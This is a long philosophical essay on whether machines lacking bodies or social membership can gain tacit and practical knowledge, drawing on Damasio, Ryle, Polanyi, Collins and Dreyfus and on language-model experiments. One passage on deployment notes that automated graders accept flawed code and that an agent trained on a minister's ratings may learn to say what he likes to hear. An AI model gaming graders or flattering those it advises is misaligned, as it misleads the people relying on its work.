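In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat, and stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about the 50th card and could explain it by about the 80th. The researchers reported that these players had begun to favour the good decks earlier, and that their skin reacted more strongly in the five seconds before they drew from a bad deck. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, did not develop these reactions. They kept choosing badly,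 even though several had worked out which decks were bad.

The claim that feeling comes before knowledge has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with two groups of 20 students. One group answered the original open questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." The other rated each deck and estimated its wins and losses, after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Each time, most students in the second group could identify a deck that had paid well so far. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it, and those who chose well could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland concluded that good play could be explained without unconscious feelings, though they had not ruled out such feelings.

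They had not measured skin conductance, but Fernie and Tunney (2013) did in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*. Most of their 32 players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Until then, the players' skin reactions before drawing a card did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the difference in these reactions in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant. A later paper, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, reports a series of experiments with changing payoffs that also failed to support Damasio's hypothesis.

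The patients are better evidence for it, because they did not use what they knew. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients had trouble giving up a habit. The bad decks look good at first, and one of them pays $100 nine times before it costs the player $1,250. When other researchers reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues replied that a person needs an emotional signal to stop doing what used to pay. They also asked why patients who knew the right answer showed no skin reaction, if such reactions merely result from knowledge.

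They conceded that such patients make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports on one patient with damage on both sides of the brain who won £114 in a betting game, compared with an average of £13.97 for 33 healthy people. He was no better at picking the likely winner, but he won more when he bet high.

Even if Damasio's hypothesis is right, it depends less on the body than premise 3 does. It allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain represents a bodily state without the body entering it. The brain may need a body to learn such representations. But when a person makes a choice, the useful part would be a signal that an option is dangerous, and a machine could have a signal like that without a bodily reaction such as sweating.

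Language models have since played the game. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs so that models could not rely on having read about the original. All five models beat the 120 students who played. In the last ten of 80 rounds, the students chose good decks 62 percent of the time and the models 71 to 97 percent. The models had an advantage because each prompt listed their earlier choices and results, which the students had to remember. Still, the experiment shows that a system without a body can learn to avoid the bad decks.

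The models played differently from people. In a separate betting game, the students bet more as the odds improved, while most of the models hardly changed their bets. Li and colleagues therefore warn against substituting models for human subjects. A model that predicted others' behavior from its own would forecast a panic poorly, but it could avoid this mistake by relying on evidence about people.

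A small experiment suggests that emotion-like signals can also help a machine make decisions. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) recorded, as lists of numbers, the patterns of internal activity that emotional experiences produced in a one-billion-parameter model, and later added them back while the model made decisions. The model made good choices 52 percent of the time with a written summary of its past experiences, and 80 percent of the time with both the summary and the added pattern. The pattern alone had no significant effect. It may only have made the model give more weight to the warnings in the summary, and far larger models may not need this help.

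### Taking part without being answerable

Critics who follow Wittgenstein might consider all these scores irrelevant. *Asymmetric Communication* argues that an utterance counts as correct or justified only within a practice where participants challenge each other, ask for reasons and hold each other to what they have said. When a person talks to a language model, only the person does this. The paper's test for taking part is "not behavioral but positional": a speaker makes a commitment only if others can hold it to account and it bears the consequences. On this view, neither greater capability nor a body or feelings would give a model a place among people who answer to each other, though the paper leaves open whether future institutions could.

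The best reply is to grant that no behaviour could ever show that a system takes part in a practice. But if so, its not taking part gives no reason to expect any particular failure in its behaviour. It might still forecast a bank run accurately or pick the best of five draft announcements. An intelligence analyst who reads a foreign government's letters has no position in that government, and its members cannot challenge how he interprets the letters, yet he may foresee its collapse. A Wittgensteinian could answer that the analyst learned to read and reason among colleagues who corrected him. But that concerns how he acquired his skill, and people also correct language models during training, though nobody holds the models accountable for their mistakes as they do him. The positional test has more force for promises and commands, because a promise is worth little if nobody can hold the speaker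 to it.

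## Practical knowledge that is hard to write down

A person can understand what depositors or voters believe and still govern badly. According to an old argument, this is because mastery is a skill. On this view, people acquire skills through practice and can't put them fully into words, so a system that learns from written records must miss part of them. The argument supports premise 3 without relying on feelings or accountability.

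Aristotle wrote in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at geometry, but that nobody expects them to be prudent. By prudence he meant the ability to deliberate well about what to do, and he thought political wisdom was the same disposition applied to a city. Geometry deals with abstractions, which a clever child can grasp, but prudence also requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years. For example, a person may go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by not knowing that the water in front of him is heavy. Aristotle wrote that young people "merely use the proper language" on subjects that depend on experience.

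Aristotle thought the young lacked practical wisdom because they had met too few cases. A language model has been trained on accounts of far more cases than any statesman has met, which weakens the comparison critics could draw between models and the young. Aristotle also thought people could benefit from experience they did not have, since he advised them to heed the unproved opinions of the old, because "experience has given them an eye". Clausewitz later wrote similarly of the commander's eye. Nobody can learn from reading whether the water in front of them is heavy, though, so a model has to get that information from a sensor or a person.

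### Ryle's chess player

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Telling him when to apply each maxim does not solve the problem, since he could apply that advice stupidly. If every intelligent act first required intelligently considering a fact, nobody could begin to act intelligently. Ryle concluded that knowing how to persuade juries or conduct battles cannot consist of knowing facts.

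Ryle thought that maxims mainly help beginners, and called them "banisters for toddlers". People learn a skill through exercises, with a teacher who corrects them and shows them examples. Ryle contrasted this training with drill, which produces habits such as a circus seal's tricks. A recruit who learns to read maps also learns to notice and correct his own mistakes.

Ryle's argument is a good one against a system that only stores and looks up facts. But a language model learns by making predictions that its training corrects, which is more like practice than memorizing maxims. Ryle could reply that this is only drill, but he also suggested a test that a machine can pass or fail. Someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley, but cannot use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley, does not really know the distance.

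Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's distinction in "Knowing How" (2001). They pointed out that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same grammatical form as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", which clearly means that she knows a fact. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride a bicycle. But she could know this about a cyclist's way of riding just from watching him, without knowing how to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that she must know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the way of riding as something to do.

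Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That* also questions the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, much of the recent debate misrepresents Ryle. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that skill consists of facts, a fact that people must know in a practical way may be as hard to write down as the skill Ryle described, so the outcome of the debate matters less for machines than it might seem.

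### Apprentices, officers and farmers

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He pointed out that people can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott applied a similar idea to government in "Rationalism in Politics" (1947). According to Falck's *Romanticism in Politics*, Oakeshott thought that people can learn technical knowledge from a book or a correspondence course, but can acquire practical knowledge only through continuous contact with someone who practises it. He criticized "Rationalists" for believing that technical knowledge is the only kind. In the extract in Education State's *Rationalism in Education* (2015), he wrote that intelligent civilians who became officers had little trouble learning the technique of command,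 but remained at a disadvantage beside regular officers, whose education had included the "feelings and emotions" of the profession. His only evidence was his own impression. Regular officers had also usually served longer, so their advantage may simply have come from more practice.

The American political scientist James C. Scott gave a more detailed account in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), arguing that states caused disasters, such as the collectivization of Soviet farms, partly because planners ignored what local people knew about their own land and work. In one of his examples, Squanto, a Native American, reportedly told settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A date from an almanac would have been wrong in a late spring. Squanto's rule adjusts to the weather, yet it fits into a sentence. A distant planner would lack it mainly because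 nobody had collected the thousands of rules like it.

Scott also told a story about a physician who was unusually good at detecting early syphilis but could not explain how he did it. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks and worked out that he was reacting to a slight tremor of the eyes. Other doctors could then look for the tremor too.

### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

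In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins distinguished three reasons why knowledge may stay unspoken.

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, because they want to keep it secret, assume that others have it or fail to realize that it matters. For example, a party's chief organizer in parliament may know which members owe each other favours and never write it down.
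- Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Collins's example is riding the bicycle in traffic, which requires knowing what drivers expect and what a glance from one of them means. These conventions differ between countries and change over time.

Polanyi had shown that physics can describe balancing. A cyclist who moves at speed v and leans at an angle θ stays balanced by steering along a curve of radius

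r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Nobody rides by working this out, but Collins argued that a rider who could calculate fast enough might do so. Engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles. The difficulty of putting somatic knowledge into words therefore reflects the limits of human bodies and brains, and it need not stop a machine.

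Soldiers in the field need a lot of somatic knowledge, but ministers and central bankers need little of it to make their decisions. Economics, war and politics all involve relational knowledge, such as private bargains, classified plans and a trader's real reasons for selling. Any person or machine without access to these secrets would be at a disadvantage.

Collective knowledge is probably the most important kind in these fields, since they depend so much on what people accept. Whether an ultimatum is a bluff, or whether a loyal member of parliament's complaint signals a revolt, depends on conventions that the participants keep adjusting. Collins doubts that anyone could make this knowledge explicit and thinks a machine would have to take part in society to acquire it. If he is right, lacking a body is less of an obstacle than lacking involvement in society, and his idea of interactional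 expertise implies that conversation can provide much of that involvement.

### Learning what nobody can state

Records of experts' behaviour may still contain enough information to learn a rule that the experts follow but cannot state. Engineers cannot write down how people recognize faces, but systems they have trained on large numbers of photographs recognize faces well. Few English speakers can state the rules of English grammar, yet language models write grammatical English. Tacit knowledge was a much greater obstacle for the programs Dreyfus first criticized, because programmers had to write those programs' rules by hand.

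*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could also put such knowledge into words. It used real online conversations in which tutors taught mathematics to children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a mistake, and the data included a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. In one excerpt, a child said that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the expert's reply was to suggest drawing the cookies and erasing three.

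The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It listed eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort and asking questions that lead the student to the answer. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write two other sets of guidance, one without seeing any conversations and one based on the conversations but with exactly three steps.

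In one experiment, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the eight steps averaged 0.25 points higher than those based on the interviews, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own.

In another experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies themselves. The table shows the average gap between the experts' scores and theirs, for usefulness and caring only. A negative number means the novices scored higher.

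| Guidance the novices received | Gap to the experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in three steps | 0.46 |
| Three-step framework from expert interviews | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, in any form | −0.09 |

The last group did significantly better than every other group, so the model's eight steps contained something useful that the interviews had not captured. Compared with the interview framework, though, the steps mainly made replies more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. GPT-4o did about as well overall with general tutoring tips from two college websites as with the eight steps, although the eight steps led to more useful replies.

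Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of the replies mostly agreed with GPT-4o's scores (a correlation of 0.71), but nobody measured whether any child learned more. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the guidance it extracted worked no better than giving no guidance.

The experiments probably recovered what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could put into words but happen not to. Tutors can easily say that one should acknowledge a student's effort, but those interviewed had emphasized encouragement less. A better test for knowledge that people cannot put into words is whether a model can learn it without having to state it.

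Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, came closer to such a test. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them from seven fields, including law, journalism, mathematics and fiction. People had made these judgements in the ordinary course of things, such as by accepting a paper or voting for a story. For each of 42 tasks, the researchers trained one model to predict the judgements from scores on explicit criteria, and another to predict them from the texts themselves as well. A program could check some of the criteria, and a language model judged the others from written descriptions.

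They measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in an online forum, the criteria reached 0.665 and the model that also learned from the texts reached 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57

or 57 percent. The criteria captured at least 85 percent in law, journalism, mathematics and programming, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. One of the tasks closest to government was predicting whether a US agency would respond to a public comment on a proposed rule. There the two models differed by only about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the stories.

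The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues note that this fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but they do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. Software collected or generated the criteria, and criteria written by experts in each field might have captured more.

These results support Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, since even a long list of criteria missed part of what people preferred. But they count against the conclusion that machines cannot learn such knowledge, because a model learned the missing part from records of people's choices. The method can detect unstated knowledge only if a trained model has learned it, so the results leave open how much more people know. Predicting which story readers will like is also easier than writing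 one they will like.

### Skill that leaves no record

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most skills leave no record from which they could be learned. People have written descriptions, commentary and advice about most tasks, but they have rarely recorded the steps of doing them. Programming is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed compares training a model for most other tasks to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He adds that learning more efficiently from data would not help where the relevant data does not exist.

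Reed admits he makes his claims boldly, and he supports them mostly with examples. He also overlooks that statutes, military orders and central banks' announcements are also made of words, and that archives contain drafts and minutes showing how officials wrote them. The expert tutors' replies were also text, which may be one reason GPT-4o could learn from them. A system would learn much less about a summit where two leaders settled the main dispute on a private walk.

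Even a complete transcript shows only what happened after the moves people made. Somebody has to make a different offer to find out whether it would have ended the talks. This is why Ryle's pupils need exercises as well as examples. Reed describes planning for weeks before a twelve-hour board game and finding his plans useless about five minutes in. He argues that a laboratory cannot simulate this kind of practice for markets, because the simulator has no information about what people want until they act. This problem is serious for new situations but less so for familiar ones, as GPT-4.5's accurate estimates of what Americans consider appropriate suggest.

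Reed expects AI systems to get the missing practice when companies deploy them throughout the economy. This is plausible for some work. An agent that negotiates small purchases could make thousands of offers a day and see the results quickly, and developers could train a single model on the experience of every copy, giving it more practice than any human apprentice gets.

Monetary policy offers little practice. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so it makes about 80 decisions a decade. Each can take a year or more to affect inflation, and by then many other things have affected it too. Major wars and constitutional crises are rarer still. But human officials get no more practice at these decisions than a machine would, so the shortage is an advantage for them only if they learn more from each case. They may do so because they can draw on a lifetime of dealing with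 other people.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from deployment. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one well-known programming test. If developers train an agent on a minister's ratings of its advice, it may learn what the minister likes to hear. Human advisers learn this too, but some also see the policy fail and remember the failure.

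This kind of practice depends more on having a position in an institution than on having a body. A junior diplomat may take notes at negotiations for years before leading one, and after the meetings her seniors tell her what she missed. An agent could learn the same way if a foreign ministry let it into the room and the other side agreed to talk in front of it.

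## Whether understanding needs a body or a society

Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins both believed that intelligence depends on tacit knowledge and doubted that computers would acquire it, but they disagreed about what computers were missing. Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, wrote that he stressed "embedding, not embodying", while Dreyfus stressed the body and had little to say about society. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants a machine to master politics, because engineers can build a body, but a place in a society depends on the people already in it.

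### From horse races to bodies

Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), started from the premise that any fact can matter in some situation. The weight of a chess piece makes no difference to a player, but it may matter a great deal to a company that makes chess sets. Whether a fact is relevant depends on what somebody is trying to do.

His main example was betting on horses. He granted that a computer might do better than the average gambler using only the facts on a racing form, such as the horse's age and past results. But suppose the jockey's mother died yesterday. A gambler who happens to read the obituary will see at once that it matters. The computer may have stored the fact that people often do badly at work after a death in the family, but nobody will have labelled it as relevant to horse racing, because it is relevant to countless other things too. The computer would never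 finish checking everything it knows for a possible bearing on the race, but if it ignores most of what it knows, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the result.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed to solve this problem with frames, descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts that normally matter. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replied that a program would first need another frame to recognize which situation it was in, then another to choose that frame, and so on without end.

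Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they never start from neutral facts. The gambler wants to pick a winner, so he already sees the race as an effort that could go wrong in many ways. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, but notices the windows when the room gets too warm. Dreyfus traced such concerns to the body's needs and its skill in coping with its surroundings. He did not think a list of goals could replace them, because people often discover what they needed only when they get it, as when someone falls in love. He concluded that a computer could learn to act intelligently in the human world only if its program included a model of "a body very much like ours", with similar needs, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he thought nobody would ever build one.

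One part of this argument has failed, because computers without bodies now transcribe speech routinely. Dreyfus held that recognizing complex patterns is a bodily skill, and he considered speech the most striking example, since people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Computers do use the surrounding words to interpret each sound, as Dreyfus's account of the task would suggest, but they don't need a body to do so.

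The regress is also less of a problem for language models than it was for Minsky's programs. Training spreads what a language model learns across its parameters, so the model doesn't have to search a store of labelled facts, and any word in the input can affect how it interprets the others. Dreyfus himself praised the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit's brain, in which each new experience slightly changes everything the animal had already learned. Training a language model has a similar effect.

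Dreyfus could still ask how a system with no needs would come to treat one fact as more important than another. It could learn this from text written by people, who have bodies and needs and wrote mostly about things that mattered to them. A model that has never lost anyone can still learn from their writing that grief affects performance.

Dreyfus also acknowledged that some of what people notice depends on culture. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* gives the example of a mailbox, which people see as a place to mail a letter only if they have learned about mail. He counted this as a third way the body shapes a person's world, because people acquire cultural skills as well as bodily ones. But even on his account, having a body is not enough to understand what a mailbox is for, and the same is true of ballot papers, treaties and bonds.

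### A lion that could learn about chairs

Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, separated two claims that Dreyfus had conflated. Collins accepted that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but rejected the claim that each individual needs such a body to learn the language.

He explained the difference with Wittgenstein's talking lion. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints a passage from the 1990s in which he agreed that a community of talking lions would have no word for a chair as people know it, because lions' knees do not bend the right way for sitting. But a lion cub with a gift for conversation could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs as they do. People fail to understand the adult lion because its companions are lions. Similarly, there would be no language of tennis if nobody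 could play tennis, but one person could learn that language just by talking to players.

This is the basis of interactional expertise, or fluency without practical skill. In a bold version of the idea, Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans suggest that, in any test involving only language, someone who has learned entirely from conversation could in principle do as well as someone who practises the skill. They claim that such a person could make equally good judgements about tennis, though not that the person could play it. A minister needs this kind of judgement when she decides between two generals' plans.

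Critics of Dreyfus's view that understanding needs a body first cited a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was blind, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, and she had learned about the world largely from conversation and from books read aloud to her. Sacks found her highly intelligent and fluent. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued that she had learned language without moving around and handling things as other people do. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society.

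Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and that this gave her a starting point for understanding what people told her. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger also challenged Collins to explain how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that his evidence showed less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but he pointed out that the body his critics were now defending was "a vestigial thing". He thought it would be more useful to study whether and how people's ability to join in a society's talk changes as their bodies can do less. Dreyfus still held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

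Madeleine's case counts against the view that people must walk, see and handle objects to understand what others say about them. It is much weaker evidence about a machine with no body, because Madeleine could hear and feel, she got hungry, and other people looked after her. If Dreyfus was right that needs make things matter, she had the needs his argument requires. Collins and Evans also warn that Sacks is not a reliable source on this question, because he was writing about something else. They now think their bold hypothesis needs changing to allow for conditions from birth that affect how the brain develops.

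### Passing for a physicist

Collins tested his idea on himself. Since 1972 he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s he went to almost all their conferences and talked physics with them over lunch. He could not do their calculations, build their equipment or contribute to their papers. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes two tests of how well he understood the field.

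They were versions of the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. In the first, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers and had to say which came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

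He repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. One question asked which kinds of telescope astronomers should use if they received an alert a day late. The respondents were three gravitational-wave physicists, Collins, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers who did not know who wrote each answer scored it from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average totals from three groups of markers.

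| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two physicists from other fields | Marked by two social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 18 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well ahead of astronomers who worked nearby, even though the astronomers had physics degrees, heard talks on gravitational waves and sometimes reviewed papers about them. Years of conversation with specialists had apparently taught Collins more about the subject than a general training in physics had taught the astronomers. However, these were small tests of one unusually dedicated man, and the questions required explanation rather than calculation.

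Other experiments used people who had spent their whole lives listening to a group whose experience they did not share. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, asked colour-blind people to pretend to see colours normally, and judges could not distinguish their answers from those of people who did. Collins and Evans later ran similar tests with blind people. Blind people pretending to see did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people hear sighted people talk all the time, while sighted people rarely hear blind people talk. Collins and Evans had expected the tests with blind people to reveal the limits of learning from talk, and were surprised when they did not.

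All these people had bodies and other senses, so the tests cannot show that a machine would do equally well. They do show that someone can talk about an experience as others do without having had it. Conversation cannot make a colour-blind person see the difference between red and green as others see it, but it can teach him what people with normal sight say about it.

Collins also found that his expertise had faded. By 2015 he was attending no more than about one meeting a year. One question was why a future detector should go underground, and he was sure the physicists had answered it wrongly. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, which had been the accepted view when he was last close to the field. Physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground were a more serious problem. He thought a short conversation would have corrected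 his mistake.

A language model whose training stopped a year ago has the same weakness. But physicists had published the newer view by 2011, in a paper Collins quotes, so reading would have corrected him just as well as conversation would. A system that can search the current literature should avoid this kind of mistake. It would still miss changes that people have discussed but not yet written down.

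### What a good Turing test would ask

In 2008 Collins predicted that no machine would pass "a well-designed Turing Test" unless someone found a way to embed it in social life, which he said nobody had any idea how to do.

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, describes an experiment in which each judge spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to act like a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. LLaMa-3.1 reached 56 percent with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, reached 23 percent.

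Ma and Narayanan treat this result as proof that a system can predict language masterfully from its statistical structure alone. It does show that a machine can pass for a person in casual conversation, which many critics had thought impossible. But in Collins's games, members of a group set the questions and judge the answers, and they ask about things that outsiders tend to get wrong. Jones and Bergen instead recruited students and members of the public, who could ask whatever they liked and often made small talk. The 2015 scores show how much the choice of judges matters. The two social scientists gave everyone between 17 and 20 points and rated Collins above the real physicists, so judges like them would probably have passed almost any fluent speaker.

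Sceptics cannot keep raising the standard, however. Collins took his seven written answers as evidence that he understood gravitational-wave physics. If a language model answered similar questions equally well, he would have to say either that it had interactional expertise too or that such answers do not show understanding. He might reply that he is known to have learned by talking to physicists, while a model could have copied its answers from the literature. That reply is reasonable for old questions but much weaker if physicists write new ones with no published answers.

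In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) told several models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. They asked the models to write up the discovery for a physics journal. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole.

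The models did badly, but private conversation was not what they needed. As two such objects spiral together, the frequency of their gravitational waves rises until they plunge into each other. Just before the plunge it is roughly

f ≈ 4,400 / M hertz

where M is the combined mass in solar masses. Here M is 1,010, so f is about 4.4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below about 10 hertz. The formula is in textbooks. The models were also following an instruction to write a paper, and might have found the errors if someone had asked them to look for any. A human expert would probably have objected without being asked, which is a real difference, but it may be a difference in how readily each of them challenges a request.

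### Papers that nobody read

Collins thinks knowing what to ignore is an important part of expertise. His best-known example concerns Joseph Weber, an American physicist who claimed around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves. Hardly anyone in the field believed him. In 1996 Weber published a paper reporting that his old data matched bursts of gamma rays from space. If true, it would have been a major discovery. Collins asked physicists around the world what they thought of the paper and found that he was the only person who had read it. Everyone they talked to had stopped trusting Weber, so they did not need to find a mistake in it. Nearly twenty years later, Collins and his colleagues ran the paper through software that screens submissions to a large physics archive, and the software found nothing unusual.

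*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) discusses another such paper, in which a physics professor argued that detectors of the standard design could not work. Collins sent it to several gravitational-wave physicists. One wrote that its author "knows how to write a scientific paper", but they all decided not to pursue it. They said they had never heard of the author or the journal, that he had achieved little else, and that the journal's authors mostly cited each other. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking within small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to these conversations.

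A model could look up much of what these physicists mentioned, though, because journals, publication records and citations are public. Collins and Thorne reply that there is no rule for how much self-citation is too much, and that physicists also have to leave room for the rare outsider who turns out to be right. But a model may be able to learn such judgements from physicists' choices, as it can from readers' votes on stories. The papers physicists cite, and those they ignore for decades, are a large public record of such choices, although that record would not help much with a paper that has just appeared.

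Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, but did not ask them to judge either paper. Scientists have examined and rejected the claim, and every model said no, as one would expect when the published evidence is so clear. Collins and Thorne attribute such answers to human-written text and corrections by developers, and deny that the answers show any ability to tell good science from bad.

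To test this, Collins and Thorne made up a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had written about. In the original problem, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The chosen box has a 1/3 chance of containing the car, so the other closed box has a 2/3 chance, and switching is better. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

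In April 2025 the researchers gave this puzzle to 20 models, and all of them recommended switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but only as background or to say that it made no difference. The researchers also collected 14 replies from people, after explaining the original problem to them. They discarded two replies that gave no explanation and two that disputed the standard solution. The other ten all said that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. Someone who wants a goat should keep the first box, because it has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

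This is another case of Dreyfus's problem of relevance, and the models handled it badly. The apocalypse matters because survivors would be hungry, so Dreyfus could have used the result as evidence for his view. But none of the ten people had survived an apocalypse, and presumably few had experience milking goats. They worked out what survivors would want from common knowledge that many people have written down. The models' training text also covered famine and fuel shortages, but the models seem to have followed the familiar solution so closely that they did not use that information.

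Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle once people have discussed it online, and think that such progress would reflect changes in what humans have written. In an earlier case they describe, from 2023, ChatGPT recommended switching even when the boxes had glass doors and the contestant could see the car. It later got this right. Collins then tried a version with solid doors in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered perfectly. They admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". If nobody had written about that version, the explanation that models only absorb human solutions does not fit this result well.

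The experiment would be more convincing if a larger set of new puzzles were given to current models and to more people under the same conditions. A single puzzle shows that the models of early 2025 could miss something obvious, but not whether they lacked a body, a society or just the habit of checking whether a familiar answer still applies.

### A body, membership or private talk

The physicists who ignored Weber had bodies, belonged to a scientific community and heard what its members said in private. It is possible to have some of these without the others, and lacking each one would need a different remedy. A language model usually lacks all three, so critics can easily blame a failure on whichever one they consider most important.

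Access to physicists' private talk seems to have mattered most in the decision to ignore Weber's paper. Having a body does not seem to have helped. A completely paralysed physicist could have made the same decision if her colleagues kept talking to her, and someone who secretly recorded the physicists' lunches would have heard what they thought of Weber without belonging to their community.

Collins's later experience complicates the case. When physicists first detected a gravitational wave, in September 2015, he had access to their emails. The 104 he kept from the first two days came from 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20. He estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could follow the technical content, but he often could not tell how seriously to take it. When he told one scientist that he found an argument very weird, the scientist replied that it was less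 weird considering who had made it. Collins concluded that the meaning of written words depends on earlier dealings between people.

So access to a conversation is of limited use to someone who does not know the speakers. But knowing the speakers may only require more information. A system that had read twenty years of the same people's emails could have learned who exaggerates, who is usually right and who dislikes whom. It might have known all 45 senders better than Collins did. In politics, an assistant with access to a party's internal messages would have a similar advantage over an experienced journalist without that access.

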